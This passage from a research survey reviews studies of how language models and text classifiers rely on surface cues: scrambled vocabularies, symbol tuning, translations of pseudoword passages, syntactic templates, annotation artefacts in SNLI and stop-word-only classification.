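Fang and colleagues ran a comparable test on prompted language models, scrambling both the labelled examples and the text to be classified. The prompts contained no instructions, and the labels stayed readable.

Fang and colleagues drew the replacement lists at random, so the lists are very unlikely to have appeared in a model's pretraining data. If the model does better with a consistent list than with an inconsistent one, it must be using regularities in the prompt. They therefore treat the gap between the two conditions as a measure of how much the model learns from the prompt.

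The experiments used two sentiment tasks, SST-2 (film reviews) and Amazon reviews, along with HellaSwag and WinoGrande. In HellaSwag, the model picks the best of four continuations of a text. In WinoGrande, it decides which of two people or things fills a blank in a sentence. The table gives accuracy with 20 examples, first under inconsistent and then under consistent replacement.

| Task | Share of vocabulary replaced | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
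|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50% | 58.3 → 63.1 | 69.0 → 73.5 | 67.7 → 72.7 | 70.5 → 74.2 |
| Amazon | 60% | 64.7 → 72.3 | 72.6 → 77.9 | 77.2 → 80.2 | 80.8 → 85.0 |
| HellaSwag | 30% | 29.7 → 31.9 | 52.8 → 62.3 | 25.9 → 26.1 | 37.1 → 36.6 |
| WinoGrande | 10% | 53.7 → 55.5 | 61.3 → 62.5 | 53.4 → 53.1 | 63.5 → 63.5 |

All four models did better on both sentiment tasks when the replacements were consistent. With 50 examples, consistency raised Llama 3.1 8B from 72.5% to 82.6% on Amazon reviews. The gain on these reviews was largest when Fang and colleagues replaced between 40% and 60% of the vocabulary. With less replacement, the models had few replaced words to decipher, and above about 70% the task became too hard whether or not the replacements were consistent.

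On Amazon reviews, the scores under inconsistent replacement are well above 50%, mainly because 40% of the vocabulary stayed the same, as noted earlier. Suppose a review contains three words that each reveal its sentiment, and each has a 40% chance of staying. All three disappear in 0.6³ = 22% of cases. A classifier that answers correctly whenever one remains, and guesses otherwise, would score

1 − 0.22 / 2 = 89%

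The models did worse than this, probably because the replacement also adds misleading words. It draws new words from the same pool as the replaced ones, so "terrible" can end up in a glowing review. The readable labels also help, because a model given "positive" or "negative" after each example can identify the task as sentiment classification and apply what it learned in pretraining to the unreplaced words.

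### What the gap measures

A gap on the sentiment tasks doesn't necessarily mean that a model inferred what the replaced words stood for. In an example from Fang and colleagues, "today" replaces "love". "Today" then appears mostly in reviews labelled positive, so a model can associate it with that label without linking it to "love". A bag-of-words classifier learns this kind of association during training. Fang and colleagues also favoured examples containing words that were replaced in the test review, which helps a model that only associates words with labels as well as one that infers their original meanings.

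This would explain why the gaps are mostly smaller on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, where the label is the number of the right option and no single word goes with option 1 more than with option 2. The HellaSwag gaps were also small because Llama and OLMo were close to guessing, where chance is 25%, and had little accuracy to gain or lose. The WinoGrande gaps were also small because Fang and colleagues replaced only a tenth of the vocabulary, which left little to decode. They also tried replacing only nouns on these two tasks, in case the complexity of the texts was the obstacle. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap shrank from 2.2 to 1.5 points on HellaSwag and grew from 1.8 to 2.4 on WinoGrande.

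Qwen2.5 is the exception, with a gap of 9.5 points on HellaSwag. Some of that gap could come from repetition within a single question. In one HellaSwag example, a man sits at a piano, and consistent replacement turns "piano" into "titled" in both the question and the options. Inconsistent replacement would usually put different words in the two places. A model could benefit from seeing the same word in both without learning anything from the examples. To separate the two effects, a tester could keep the list fixed within each text but change it between texts, which would preserve the repetitions but give the model no list to learn. Fang and colleagues didn't include this condition.

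The smallest gaps are best read as zero, although Fang and colleagues mark some of them as statistically significant. They report a p-value of 0.000 for OLMo's gain of 0.2 points on HellaSwag. The test set had at most 1,000 questions and they ran it three times, so a gain of 0.2 points is at most nine answers, even allowing for rounding. They used McNemar's test, which compares the number of answers that went from wrong to right with the number that went from right to wrong. Even if nine answers went from wrong to right and none went the other way, the p-value would be about 0.003, so the reported value can't be right if they tested the answers from those three runs.

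The larger model didn't consistently show a larger gap. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters was more accurate than the 8-billion version in both conditions, but its gap on Amazon reviews was 4.3 points with 20 examples and 3.7 with 50, compared with 7.6 and 10.1 for the smaller model. On the other tasks, its gap was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller. The larger model already scored 82.0% on Amazon reviews under inconsistent replacement with 50 examples, so it had less room to improve. Fang and colleagues tested no larger models, and the models they tested answered immediately. A model that reasons in writing before it answers could try to reconstruct the replacement list explicitly, so these results may not apply well to the best current systems.

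Fang and colleagues also looked for signs of decoding inside Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced 30 common words and used the logit lens, which converts the numbers in a model's middle layers into a ranking of possible next tokens. Just before each replaced word, they compared the rank of the original word with the rank of its replacement. Under consistent replacement, the replacement gradually overtook the original as the number of examples grew. Under inconsistent replacement, there was no trend. Fang and colleagues call this evidence promising but weak. A simpler explanation could be that language models tend to rank words higher if they have already occurred in the text, and the same new word recurs only under consistent replacement. Its rank could therefore rise even if the model hasn't linked it to the old word.

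### Training on words that change with every text

One way to keep a model from relying too much on the fixed meanings of words is to train it on words whose meanings keep changing. *Lexinvariant Language Models* takes this to the extreme. Its models, described in the previous section, have random embeddings that change with every text, so they can only use how tokens recur and occur together in that text.

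A toy language from the paper illustrates how this can work. The language has only two possible texts, "babbbb" and "ababab", which are equally common. The model has this information but isn't told whether someone has exchanged the two letters. After reading "aba", it can't predict the next letter. The text could be "ababab" unchanged, in which case "b" comes next, or "babbbb" with the letters exchanged, in which case "a" does. If the next letter is "b", only "ababab" fits, and the model can predict the rest with certainty.

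The paper proves that a model of this kind can predict almost as well as an ordinary one if the text is long enough. With T for the length of the text, d for the size of the vocabulary and ε for the average difference between the two models' predictions, the guarantee holds with high probability when

T ≥ (d / ε⁴) × (logarithmic factors)

Halving the difference therefore takes about 16 times as much text. Moving from 128 characters to a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens takes about 250 times as much text.

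The experiments fit this pattern. The researchers trained models with 150 million parameters on texts of 512 tokens and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between. With single characters as tokens, the gap between the lexinvariant model and an ordinary model narrowed over the text, and the lexinvariant model ended at a perplexity of 3.38, against 2.00 for the ordinary one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the gap narrowed much more slowly because most words occurred once or not at all in so short a text.

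The researchers trained a small additional network to recover the original characters from the character model's internal values, to check whether the model had worked out which character stood for which. Near the end of each text, the network recovered 99.6% of characters correctly on average. This is much stronger evidence of decoding than Fang and colleagues found in Llama, but the test used an alphabet, where every symbol recurs many times within a few hundred characters.

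The main gain was on two artificial tasks with arbitrary symbols. In one, the model read a list of pairs such as "A→2, C→4" and had to give the partner of a symbol. In the other, it had to rearrange symbols by following a few examples. The paper reports that lexinvariant models were four times as accurate as ordinary ones on average, but the plain averages of its results are 70% and 23%, which is closer to three times.

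Much of the difference came from rare symbols. When the researchers drew symbols according to how often they occur in normal text, the ordinary models' average rose to 50%, while the lexinvariant models' average stayed at 69%. With this sampling, the ordinary model did better in one of the twelve comparisons. The researchers think ordinary models benefit here from guessing common letters.

The drawback is that the model has no lasting knowledge of words. The researchers consider it unsuitable for practical tasks because each text would have to define every word it uses.

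They therefore also tried a partial version that reassigned each token with a probability of 20%. They tested it on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, with three examples in the prompt. Compared with an ordinary model of similar size, it was 25% more likely to improve performance on a task than to harm it. They mention resistance to noise and misleading inputs as a possible benefit but didn't test it, so it is still unknown whether partial reassignment makes a text classifier less dependent on single words.

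### Training on arbitrary labels

A milder remedy changes only the labels and leaves the text alone. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) observed that a prompt usually reveals the task even without its examples. If the labels are "positive" and "negative", a model can classify the text using what it learned about sentiment in earlier training. The researchers removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols such as "foo" and "bar", so that only the examples revealed the task. They then fine-tuned Flan-PaLM, a family of Google models already trained to follow instructions, on 22 datasets in this form. The symbols came from a set of about 30,000 numbers, letter strings and unrelated words.

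They tested the models on eleven other datasets, with new symbols. On the six datasets with two labels, they also tried flipped labels, where positive examples are labeled "negative" and vice versa, so the model has to follow the examples rather than the normal meaning of the words. The table gives average accuracy before and after the extra training.

| Model | Normal labels, with instructions | Arbitrary labels, with instructions | Flipped labels |
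|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 42.4 | 42.4 | 50 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 63.9 → 57.6 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 26.5 → 53.0 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 74.3 → 75.5 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 23.8 → 57.5 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 82.2 → 84.4 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 20.7 → 54.7 |

All three models became much better at using arbitrary labels. The improvement came from the choice of training data rather than from the extra training. When Wei and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter model the same amount of additional ordinary instruction training, it reached only 44.4% with arbitrary labels.

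The gain on flipped labels is large, but the final scores are low. Before the extra training, the models mostly kept to the normal meaning of "positive" and "negative", so they scored far below 50%. Afterwards they no longer kept to the normal meaning, but on average they followed the flipped one only slightly more often than chance, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. A model that followed the examples reliably would score about as high as it does with normal labels.

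Despite its gains elsewhere, the smallest model lost 6.3 points with normal labels when the prompt contained instructions and 7.3 when it didn't. When Wei and colleagues trained the same model with only numbers as symbols, it instead gained 3.0 and 3.9 points in those conditions. It still reached 54.0% with arbitrary labels and instructions, but only 33.3% on flipped labels. Training with unrelated words as symbols gave the best results on flipped labels for every model size but, for the smallest model, the worst results with normal labels. Wei and colleagues suggest that a small model trained on word symbols may come to treat every label as arbitrary, even when the label's meaning would help.

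Symbol tuning reduces a model's reliance on what the labels mean, which is separate from its reliance on particular words in the text. Suppose a model judges actions only by whether the word "stole" occurs. After symbol tuning, it could learn from the prompt to answer "foo" where it used to answer "wrong", while still checking only for "stole".

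## Classifying text whose content words are nonsense

Testers can replace every content word with a pseudoword and give the model no labelled examples in the same nonsense, unlike the scrambled prompts of Fang and colleagues, which included such examples. The model then can't learn which new words go with which label, so it must rely on what the replacement left unchanged. "I snaded the dorvet" keeps almost no useful clues, but a passage of a few sentences can keep a surprising number.

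### What survives in a short passage

Take this passage, which most people would label "wrong":

> I found a wallet with $340 in it. A woman had dropped it, and she was crying. I didn't return the wallet to her.

With pseudowords for the content words, it becomes:

> I plimmed a dorvet with $340 in it. A brusk had crelled it, and she was vonning. I didn't snade the dorvet to her.

| What remains | Where | What it gives away |
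|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | "I", "she", "her" | The narrator did something that involved a woman |
| Prepositions and word order | "with $340 in it", "snade the dorvet to her" | A dorvet can hold things, and "snade" is probably a verb like "give", "send" or "return" |
| Numbers and symbols | "$340" | The dorvet contains money, so it may be a bag or a wallet |
| Endings and auxiliary verbs | "had crelled", "was vonning" | The woman did something to the dorvet before the narrator plimmed it, and she was in the middle of doing something else |
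| Negation | "didn't" | The narrator did not hand the dorvet over |
| Repetition and articles | "a dorvet", "the dorvet" | Both phrases refer to the same object |
| Capitals and punctuation | Throughout | The passage makes three statements and contains no names |

From these clues, a reader might guess that the narrator kept a woman's money, but another passage leaves exactly the same clues: "I recovered a bag with $340 in it. A thief had snatched it, and she was protesting. I didn't return the bag to her." Most people would call it acceptable not to return the bag to the thief. The clues narrow down what the passage could mean, and the reader guesses the rest from what people usually write.

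A model that labels the nonsense passage "wrong" may have inferred roughly what the words stood for, or it may have learned that sentences like "I didn't … to her" usually appear alongside blame.

### Translating nonsense back into English

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, asked language models to translate "Jabberwocky" language, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, into ordinary English. In these texts, pseudowords replace the content words. One example, from an unpublished story, is "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". On its own, the sentence could mean almost anything. Given the surrounding sentences, which were also full of pseudowords, a model translated it as "He dragged a spare chair". The original was "He dragged a second chair".

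Another of their texts is a legal passage on what happens when the law of a US state conflicts with federal law. In one version they replaced every content word with "BLANK", so that it began "In the BLANK BLANK, BLANK BLANK has BLANK over any BLANK BLANK's BLANK". Google's Gemini 3 Pro recovered the legal argument. It also correctly named Massachusetts as the state in the example, although nothing in the text identifies a state. It probably drew on real legal disputes in its training data. But it got the subject of the Massachusetts law wrong. The law in the original required extra information on hearing aid labels, while the one in Gemini's translation required warnings on cigarette packages.

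Restoring one word of a Reddit post changed much of the model's translation. The original post asked whether ontbijtspek, a Dutch bacon, is eaten raw. The model first translated the nonsense version as a question about the safety of MSG, a flavour enhancer, from a Chinese grocery. When the researchers restored the word "Netherlands", the model translated the post as a question about smoked beef from a Dutch supermarket. The writer had searched in "both Frare and Nebb", which the model translated first as "Google and Wikipedia" and then as "English and Dutch".

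Neither translation named the right food, but both kept most of the story, in which someone buys a product, tastes it, reads the label and starts to worry. A classifier that sorts posts by topic could therefore have labelled this one "food safety" even without the hint, though one that had to identify the product would have failed both times.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also used a post from the sports site ESPN that appeared on the same day, so the model had very probably not seen it in training. The replacement did not change the numbers "88" and "884". Exact figures can be very informative in sports writing, so a good translation would not necessarily show that the model relied on sentence structure.

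### The larger translation study

The researchers picked these examples as illustrations. In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) tested 150 passages from podcasts, screenplays and fiction, averaging 557 tokens. A program separated each content word from its ending, replaced the stem with a pseudoword that looked as little like English words as possible, and put the ending back. Each stem got the same pseudoword throughout a passage. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then translated the passages, with instructions to ignore any resemblance to real words and to guess instead of writing "something".

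Lupyan and Yang scored each translation by comparing its embedding with that of the original, on a scale where 1 means identical. The translations averaged .59 against their originals and .43 against other passages of the same genre, so they were not just generic examples of their genre.

It is hard to say how good a score of .59 is. Lupyan and Yang acknowledge that in the middle of the scale, a translation with the right gist but few correct details scores about the same as one with the wrong gist and some correct details. In one of their examples, the original sentence describes an old mare grazing on a hillside, but the translation, which scored .64, describes a young person playing by a path. A classifier that relied on this translation would get the topic wrong.

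Removing auxiliary verbs, either alone or together with prepositions, significantly lowered scores. So did removing capitals and numbers, and so did reducing all punctuation to full stops. Passages with a larger share of function words were easier to translate.

Repetition mattered less than it seems to in the wallet passage. When "BLANK" replaced every stem, the model could no longer tell which words recurred, but the average score stayed the same. The results varied more, with some passages becoming unrecoverable and others easier. Pseudowords may sometimes mislead the model, so that removing them makes up for the lost repetition.

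The model recovered common words much more easily than rare ones. The best-translated words included "think", "know", "want" and "tell". This limits what the result implies for classification, because a label often depends on a rarer, more specific word. A model might recover "I … told her" but miss whether the narrator confessed or lied.

Memory of the original text explains some of the best results. The highest score, .99, was for a passage from *Great Expectations*, which GPT-5.1 had almost certainly seen in training. To measure the effect of memory, Lupyan and Yang matched nine texts from sources in the pretraining data with nine unpublished student essays on the same topics. The familiar texts averaged .69 and the essays .61. They report that this difference is not statistically reliable, but nine pairs are too few to exclude a moderate advantage for familiar texts. The model can also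 do well on a text it has never seen. One unpublished essay scored .92, while a Wikipedia excerpt on the same topic scored .54.

According to Lupyan and Yang, only reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, can do this. Models that have only been pretrained fail completely, and models that follow instructions but answer immediately do badly. A fine-tuned BERT classifier produces its label in a single pass, so these results give little reason to expect the same ability from it.

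People also find such texts very difficult, but not impossible. Lupyan and Yang describe an experiment in which adults read a 600-word children's story once, with pseudowords in the text. Afterwards, 38% correctly chose "an insect" as the meaning of "stronk", which had replaced "cricket", compared with none of the people who hadn't read the story.

### Whether the pseudowords themselves help

Pseudowords can carry some meaning through their sound and spelling. Many English words that begin with "gl", such as "glitter" and "glow", relate to light, so "glape" might suggest something shiny. If models used such cues, their translations would depend less on sentence structure.

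Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, found little sign that models agree with Italian speakers about what pseudowords mean. They gave five models a real word and two pseudowords, and asked which pseudoword was closer in meaning to the real word. The models' answers matched those of individual people, from a group of 60 Italian speakers, 48.5% to 58.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Only one of the ten results (five models with two prompts each) was reliably above chance.

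The older program fastText, which builds a word's embedding from the short letter sequences it contains, agreed with people 66.3% of the time. That is close to the maximum. Participants disagreed with each other so often that, by the paper's measure, always giving the most popular answer would have matched individual participants at most about 71% of the time. The comparison favours fastText, since the original experimenters had used its similarity scores to choose the words.

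The models did somewhat better when they were given one pseudoword and chose between two real words. GPT-4o reached 59.7% with one of the prompts, about the same as fastText's 58.1%. But most models were inconsistent. Across three runs, they gave the same answer every time on 16% to 60% of the items, depending on the model and prompt, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the way models split words could explain the result. GPT-4o splits "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", none of which is a meaningful part of an Italian word. Whatever the cause, the result fits the view that the models based their English translations mainly on the words around the pseudowords.

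Structure alone seems to help much less when a model reads only one sentence. Wu and Khosla compared the internal representations of 16 models on natural sentences, sentences with pseudowords, and word lists, using 750 items per condition. Agreement between models, measured as a correlation, was highest for natural sentences and still about .48 after they replaced one content word with a pseudoword. It fell to .38 for lists of real words, .34 for sentences with pseudowords as content words, and .31 for lists of pseudowords.

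Sentence structure therefore added only .03 to the agreement between models on pseudowords. If models routinely inferred the missing meanings from context, agreement on sentences with pseudowords should probably have been closer to agreement on natural sentences. But two models can represent a text similarly without either understanding it, and single sentences give far less context than the passages in the translation study.

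### Following rules for an invented language

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tried to create a conflict between following meaning and reproducing familiar patterns. Their title refers to the claim that language models only recombine surface patterns from their training text. The researchers described invented languages in ordinary English, without examples, and asked models to use them. To follow the description, a model had to produce text that looked very unlike normal English.

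In one experiment, the models wrote stories from three prompts. The first was a request for an ordinary English story. The second was a request for an English story, with a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. The third described the same letter pairs as the building blocks of a new language and was a request for a story in that language. The table gives the median share of rare letter pairs in 50 stories per prompt.

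| Model | Ordinary story | Letter pairs listed, English requested | Letter pairs described as a language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

The last two columns differ greatly, so the instructions mattered. The columns would be similar if the models had only repeated unusual strings from the prompt. Llama, which was not trained to follow instructions, used almost no rare pairs in any condition, and its results for the last two did not differ significantly.

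Counting letter pairs is a weak test of whether a story means anything, because a random string of the listed pairs would also score highly. Zimmerman and colleagues' translation tasks are more convincing because they have correct answers. Some models matched them exactly, even on a task where the answer shared no characters with the prompt. These results make it harder to argue that models can only follow familiar surface patterns. But an explicit description of a language's rules helps a model much more than a passage of unexplained pseudowords does.

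### Answering from a familiar sentence pattern

A model can also answer correctly by recognising a sentence's pattern, regardless of its meaning. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied syntactic templates, which are common sequences of parts of speech. In their opening example, a model answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". The second question has the same template as the first but makes no sense. This example is weak evidence by itself, because "France" is a reasonable guess for almost any question whose only meaningful word is "Paris".

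Their main experiment was more controlled. They fine-tuned the language model OLMo 2 on 21,606 statements of fact, with a different template for each kind of fact. Statements that linked a place to its country, for example, read "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". They then tested the model on changed versions of the statements. In each cell of the table, the first number is the accuracy with the template the model had learned for that kind of fact, and the second is the accuracy with a template for another kind of fact.

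| Model size | Training wording | Synonyms | Antonyms | Random words, same parts of speech | Paraphrase with a new structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | .93 → .42 | .91 → .40 | .90 → .41 | .24 → .25 | .53 → .44 |
| 7 billion | .92 → .51 | .91 → .43 | .90 → .49 | .22 → .27 | .75 → .63 |
| 13 billion | .94 → .40 | .93 → .42 | .93 → .56 | .13 → .24 | .84 → .50 |

Using the wrong template roughly halved accuracy. The largest model scored .84 on a paraphrase it had never seen, but only .40 on another fact type's template, which it had seen many times. Unfamiliar wording therefore can't fully explain the drop, and the model had evidently linked each template to a kind of answer.

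The random-word column is evidence that the template alone was not enough. When Shaib and colleagues kept the parts of speech but replaced the words with random ones, accuracy dropped to between .13 and .24, so nonsense questions like the one about Paris usually didn't get the right answer.

The high scores with antonyms are less worrying than they look. In the antonym version of the country statement, X is "perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" Y. Lacking a detachment is much the same as having a connection, so the correct answer hardly changes.

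More fundamentally, calling the template a spurious cue is also questionable here, because Shaib and colleagues deliberately wrote neutral statements that didn't name the relation between X and Y. When the 7-billion-parameter model was given "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding", it answered "province" and was marked wrong because the expected answer was "Spain". But nothing in the meaning of that sentence indicates that the answer should be a country. Only the statement's form indicated which fact the question was about, and the model used it. The experiment shows that models can learn such a cue, but not that they prefer it when the meaning is also available.

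### Templates in classification

Shaib and colleagues also tested classification with models they hadn't fine-tuned themselves. They used Sentiment140, a set of tweets labelled by sentiment, and e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence supports or contradicts the other. They changed the instruction around each text but not the text itself.

For each text, they sorted the instructions by whether the model had answered correctly with the original wording, then tested synonym versions of both groups. On the tweets, OLMo 2 scored .85 with synonym versions of the instructions that had worked and .48 with synonym versions of those that had failed. GPT-4o scored .69 and .36.

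The sorting procedure could produce much of this gap. A model that does poorly with one instruction will often do poorly with a close rewording of it, even if sentence patterns play no role. The result shows that the choice of instruction affected the models, but not that the template was the cause. Random-word instructions with the same parts of speech would isolate the template better, and with those OLMo scored only .15 and .14 on the tweets. Both scores are well below chance, so OLMo probably often gave no label.

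GPT-4o did much better with random words, scoring .50 in both groups on the tweets and .89 and .74 on e-SNLI. But a model given two sentences and a list of possible labels can guess the task without a readable instruction. Shaib and colleagues call their GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they can't confirm that these models trained on the datasets. Some of the scores may also come from very few cases, since Llama 4's four scores on the tweets with instructions that had worked (.33, .67, .83 and .50) are all multiples of one sixth.

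Individual answers give some support to the idea that models rely on familiar questions. Given a cheerful tweet about making art and playing a computer game, followed by the question "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?", GPT-4o mini answered "positive", as if the "not" weren't there. It may have matched the question to the usual one and ignored the change, or treated the odd wording as a mistake.

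### Recovered meaning or familiar patterns

The translation study and the template study conflict less than they seem to, because Shaib and colleagues didn't test reasoning models, and Lupyan and Yang found that only reasoning models translate the nonsense well. A model that answers immediately could rely heavily on familiar patterns, while one that reasons first could work out a likely meaning.

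There is fairly strong evidence that reasoning models can recover the gist of a passage whose content words are nonsense. Lupyan and Yang report that models filled the gap in "my BLANK and I" with "partner" or "spouse" in one nonsense passage and with "dog" in another about training a dog. The phrase has the same form in both passages, so the models must have used the surrounding text. The evidence that they can recover the details on which many labels depend is much weaker.

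Accuracy on nonsense texts can't show whether a classifier recovers the original words. If 80% of posts containing "I didn't … the … to her" described something wrong, a model that always answered "wrong" for that pattern would score 80% on them without recovering any of the original words.

A better test would be a contrast set of paired nonsense passages that have the same sequence of parts of speech but different labels. "I plimmed the dorvet for her" suggests a favour, while "I plimmed the dorvet from her" suggests taking something away. Both "for" and "from" are prepositions, so a model that used only the sequence of parts of speech would give both sentences the same label and get one wrong.

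The model could still pass by learning that "from her" goes with blame, so the test would also need passages in which the context reverses the judgement, such as "She had plimmed the dorvet from my brusk, so I plimmed it from her". Here the narrator seems to be taking back something the woman took first, and a model must connect the two clauses to detect this. The tester should also ask for a translation in a separate run. If the model translates both passages of a pair correctly but gives them the same label, it is relying on the pattern even though it can recover the meaning.

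## How classifiers come to depend on single words

A classifier that could work out what a text means may still base its label on one word, because that word was enough to get most of the training examples right. Such words are easy to find in many datasets because people who write or collect examples tend to use certain words with certain labels. Classifiers learn these links quickly during training.

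### How annotators tie words to labels

SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs that Wu and colleagues scrambled, is the best-documented case. Its creators showed paid workers a photo caption, called the premise, and asked for three new sentences, called hypotheses. One had to be definitely true given the premise (entailment), one possibly true (neutral) and one definitely not true (contradiction). The instructions used the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and gave one hypothesis for each label:

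| Label | Example in the instructions | Habit found in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors | General words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick | Added purposes and causes, and adjectives such as "tall" and "sad" |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch | "Nobody", "no", "sleeping" and "cat" |

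Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) identified these habits in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* and call the resulting patterns annotation artefacts. They suspect that the example in the instructions encouraged some of them. "Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity, and "cat" is a quick way to contradict one of the many captions about dogs. Although no single example is wrong, the collection links words to labels much more closely than the task does.

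To measure the effect, researchers trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. Nobody can tell whether "A cat is sleeping" follows from a caption they haven't seen, but the classifier, which used only words and pairs of neighbouring words, still got 67.0% right on SNLI, where always giving the most common label gets 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more kinds of text, it got 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

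Most of the telltale words are rare. "Sleeping" occurs in 3.2% of the contradictions in SNLI and "nobody" in only 0.1%, so the 67% must come from many small cues. Length is also a cue. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, probably because workers added details to write neutral hypotheses.

The problem extends beyond SNLI. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports that Poliak and colleagues found hypothesis-only classifiers did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets. One response was to collect harder data. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a dataset whose hypotheses people wrote to fool existing models, and hypothesis-only classifiers did poorly on it. In the last two of its three rounds, however, a model given both texts scored only slightly higher than a hypothesis-only model,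 with 43.3% against 42.6% in one round and 43.0% against 41.5% in the other. A hypothesis-only classifier can therefore do poorly on a dataset simply because the dataset is hard for every classifier.

### A test for suspicious words

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give a statistical test for whether a word goes with a label more often than chance would explain. Suppose there are two equally common labels. Let n be the number of examples containing the word, and p the share of them with one particular label. Then

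z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation from 0.5. If "amazing" occurs in 400 reviews and 240 of them are positive, p is 0.6, the denominator is 0.025 and z is 4. Chance alone would produce a z of 4 or more about three times in 100,000.

A z of 4 would be convincing for a word chosen in advance, but SNLI has 28,000 distinct words, and a few of them will reach high values by luck. Gardner and colleagues therefore set a strict cutoff, equivalent to a z of about 5. "Amazing" would miss it with 400 reviews, but with 1,600 reviews and the same 60%, its z would be 8 and it would pass.

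A common word can have a high z even when its link to a label is weak. A word with 100,000 occurrences passes the cutoff when only 50.8% of them appear with one label. In SNLI, the two words with the highest z for the neutral label were "for" and "to", which fits the annotators' habit of adding a purpose ("to catch a stick"). Earlier searches for artefacts ranked words by the strength of the link, so they missed most of these common words.

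Gardner and colleagues also explain why collecting more data doesn't help. Imagine that "amazing" would be equally common in positive and negative reviews, but that people discard a share r of the negative examples containing it and write something else. For every positive example with the word, 1 − r negative ones remain, so

p = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

Discarding a third of the negative examples gives p = 0.6. If the same people write four times as many reviews, p stays at 0.6 and z doubles. Hiring more people helps only to the extent that their habits differ, and people who read the same instructions may pick up the same habits.

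To test whether models learn these links, Gardner and colleagues gave fine-tuned models single-word inputs. On SNLI, the probability of a label was 8 to 15 points higher for the 50 words with the strongest ties to it by z than for the 50 with the weakest. On RTE, a much smaller inference dataset, the difference was only 2 points, although they used a different model. Single-word inputs are very unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge, so these figures may not carry over to whole sentences.

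### Why training finds the easy words first

In the wallet classifier from the first section, a word that appears in more positive examples than negative ones gains weight early in training. At the start, each positive example raises the weights of its words by 0.05, and each negative example lowers them by the same amount. If the classifier added up these changes before applying any of them, "amazing" would get 240 increases and 160 decreases, a net of 80 increases. The same difference is the numerator of z, which equals (240 − 160) / √400.

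If a word occurs equally often with both labels, training does not teach the classifier to associate it with either one overall, even if the word decides the label together with other words. "Not" could easily be such a word in film reviews, since it turns "good" into criticism and "bad" into praise. A classifier that only adds up one weight per word cannot learn how "not" changes the meaning of other words. A network like BERT can, but early in training it can reduce its errors much faster by relying on words that occur mostly with one label.

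These words slow down the learning of other features. Once the probability a classifier gives to a review's correct label rises from 0.5 to 0.9, its error on that review falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so the weights of the other words in the review change only a fifth as much. Researchers call this effect gradient starvation. The wider tendency to learn the simplest useful feature is called simplicity bias.

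Ordinary training data rarely correct the mistake later because, as Gardner and colleagues point out, a dataset seldom contains two nearly identical texts with different labels. A rule that ignores small changes can therefore fit the data as well as the right rule, and training tends to produce the first rule if it is simpler.

### Labels from function words alone

Words that few readers would notice can predict a label. In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) deleted everything from the texts except stop words, a standard list of very common words such as "and", "of" and "the". They then shuffled the remaining words and fine-tuned BERT on them. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on each of the six datasets.

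| Dataset | BERT, full text | BERT, shuffled stop words |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 97.6 | 77.3 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 94.2 | 68.7 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 66.9 | 63.1 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 85.2 | 60.5 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 92.4 | 60.3 |
| Twitter (positive or negative emotion) | 98.4 | 57.8 |

The most striking result is on BoolQ, where this version of BERT scored less than 4 points higher with the whole question and passage than with the shuffled stop words. It may hardly have been using the passage to find the answer. For the reviews, Liusie and colleagues treat any success with stop words as spurious, which goes a little too far, because the standard list includes "not", "no" and "very", and a review with many negations is probably more likely to be a complaint.

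These scores show how well a classifier can do using only stop words, but one with access to the full text may rely on them very little. So Liusie and colleagues also trained BERT on full IMDB reviews and tested it on shuffled stop words alone. It scored 57.7%, compared with 68.7% when trained on stop words. The same architecture without pretraining scored 60.0%.

The two networks differed more clearly on tweets, where the link between stop words and labels in the film reviews no longer holds. The network without pretraining still followed that link, while BERT did so only mildly. On full tweets, BERT scored 71.2% and the other network 59.1%. Pretraining had apparently given BERT better cues, but it also improves classifiers in other ways, so the stop words may account for little of this gap.

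### Scrambled word order

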